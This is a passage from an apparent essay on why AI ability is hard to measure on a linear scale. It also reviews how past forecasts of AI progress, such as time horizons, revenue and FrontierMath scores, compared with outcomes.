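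Nobody knows which measure of AI ability would show steady progress as a straight line. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no current measure does. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but there is no reason to think that each extra point on a test is the same increase in ability. Going from 40% to 50% might take one small trick, while the next ten points might take a major advance. Test scores can therefore usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Loss has the same weakness. When OpenAI published its loss graph, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

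Lewis's argument makes claims about acceleration, including the factor of seven, less certain. It is a weaker objection to measures with real units, such as hours of work, dollars and the number of problems solved, though these measure AI's effects as well as its ability.

AI gains and IQ gains have no common unit, but each can be compared with its own past. A gain of six IQ points from embryo selection equals 20 years of the Flynn effect at its old rate, while a gain of 14 points in one year on Epoch AI's index equals a little over two years of progress at the rate before reasoning models. By that standard, embryo selection would be more sudden, at least for the child. But the comparison only shows how slow the earlier trend was in each field, not which gain in ability is larger.

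### The record of forecasts

If AI progress had been easy to extrapolate, forecasters should have done well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours for the same kind of task. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her first forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so we can't tell from it which forecast was better.

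Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% by the end of the year, and it was 94% by September.

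The leaders' success is weak evidence of foresight, because they have commercial reasons to predict fast progress whatever they know. Everyone else's errors show that AI progress has been surprising, but surprising progress can still be smooth. Someone who expected time horizons to keep growing 3.6-fold a year, when they actually grew tenfold a year, would have guessed too low by a factor of about 4.6 after 18 months, even without any sudden jump.
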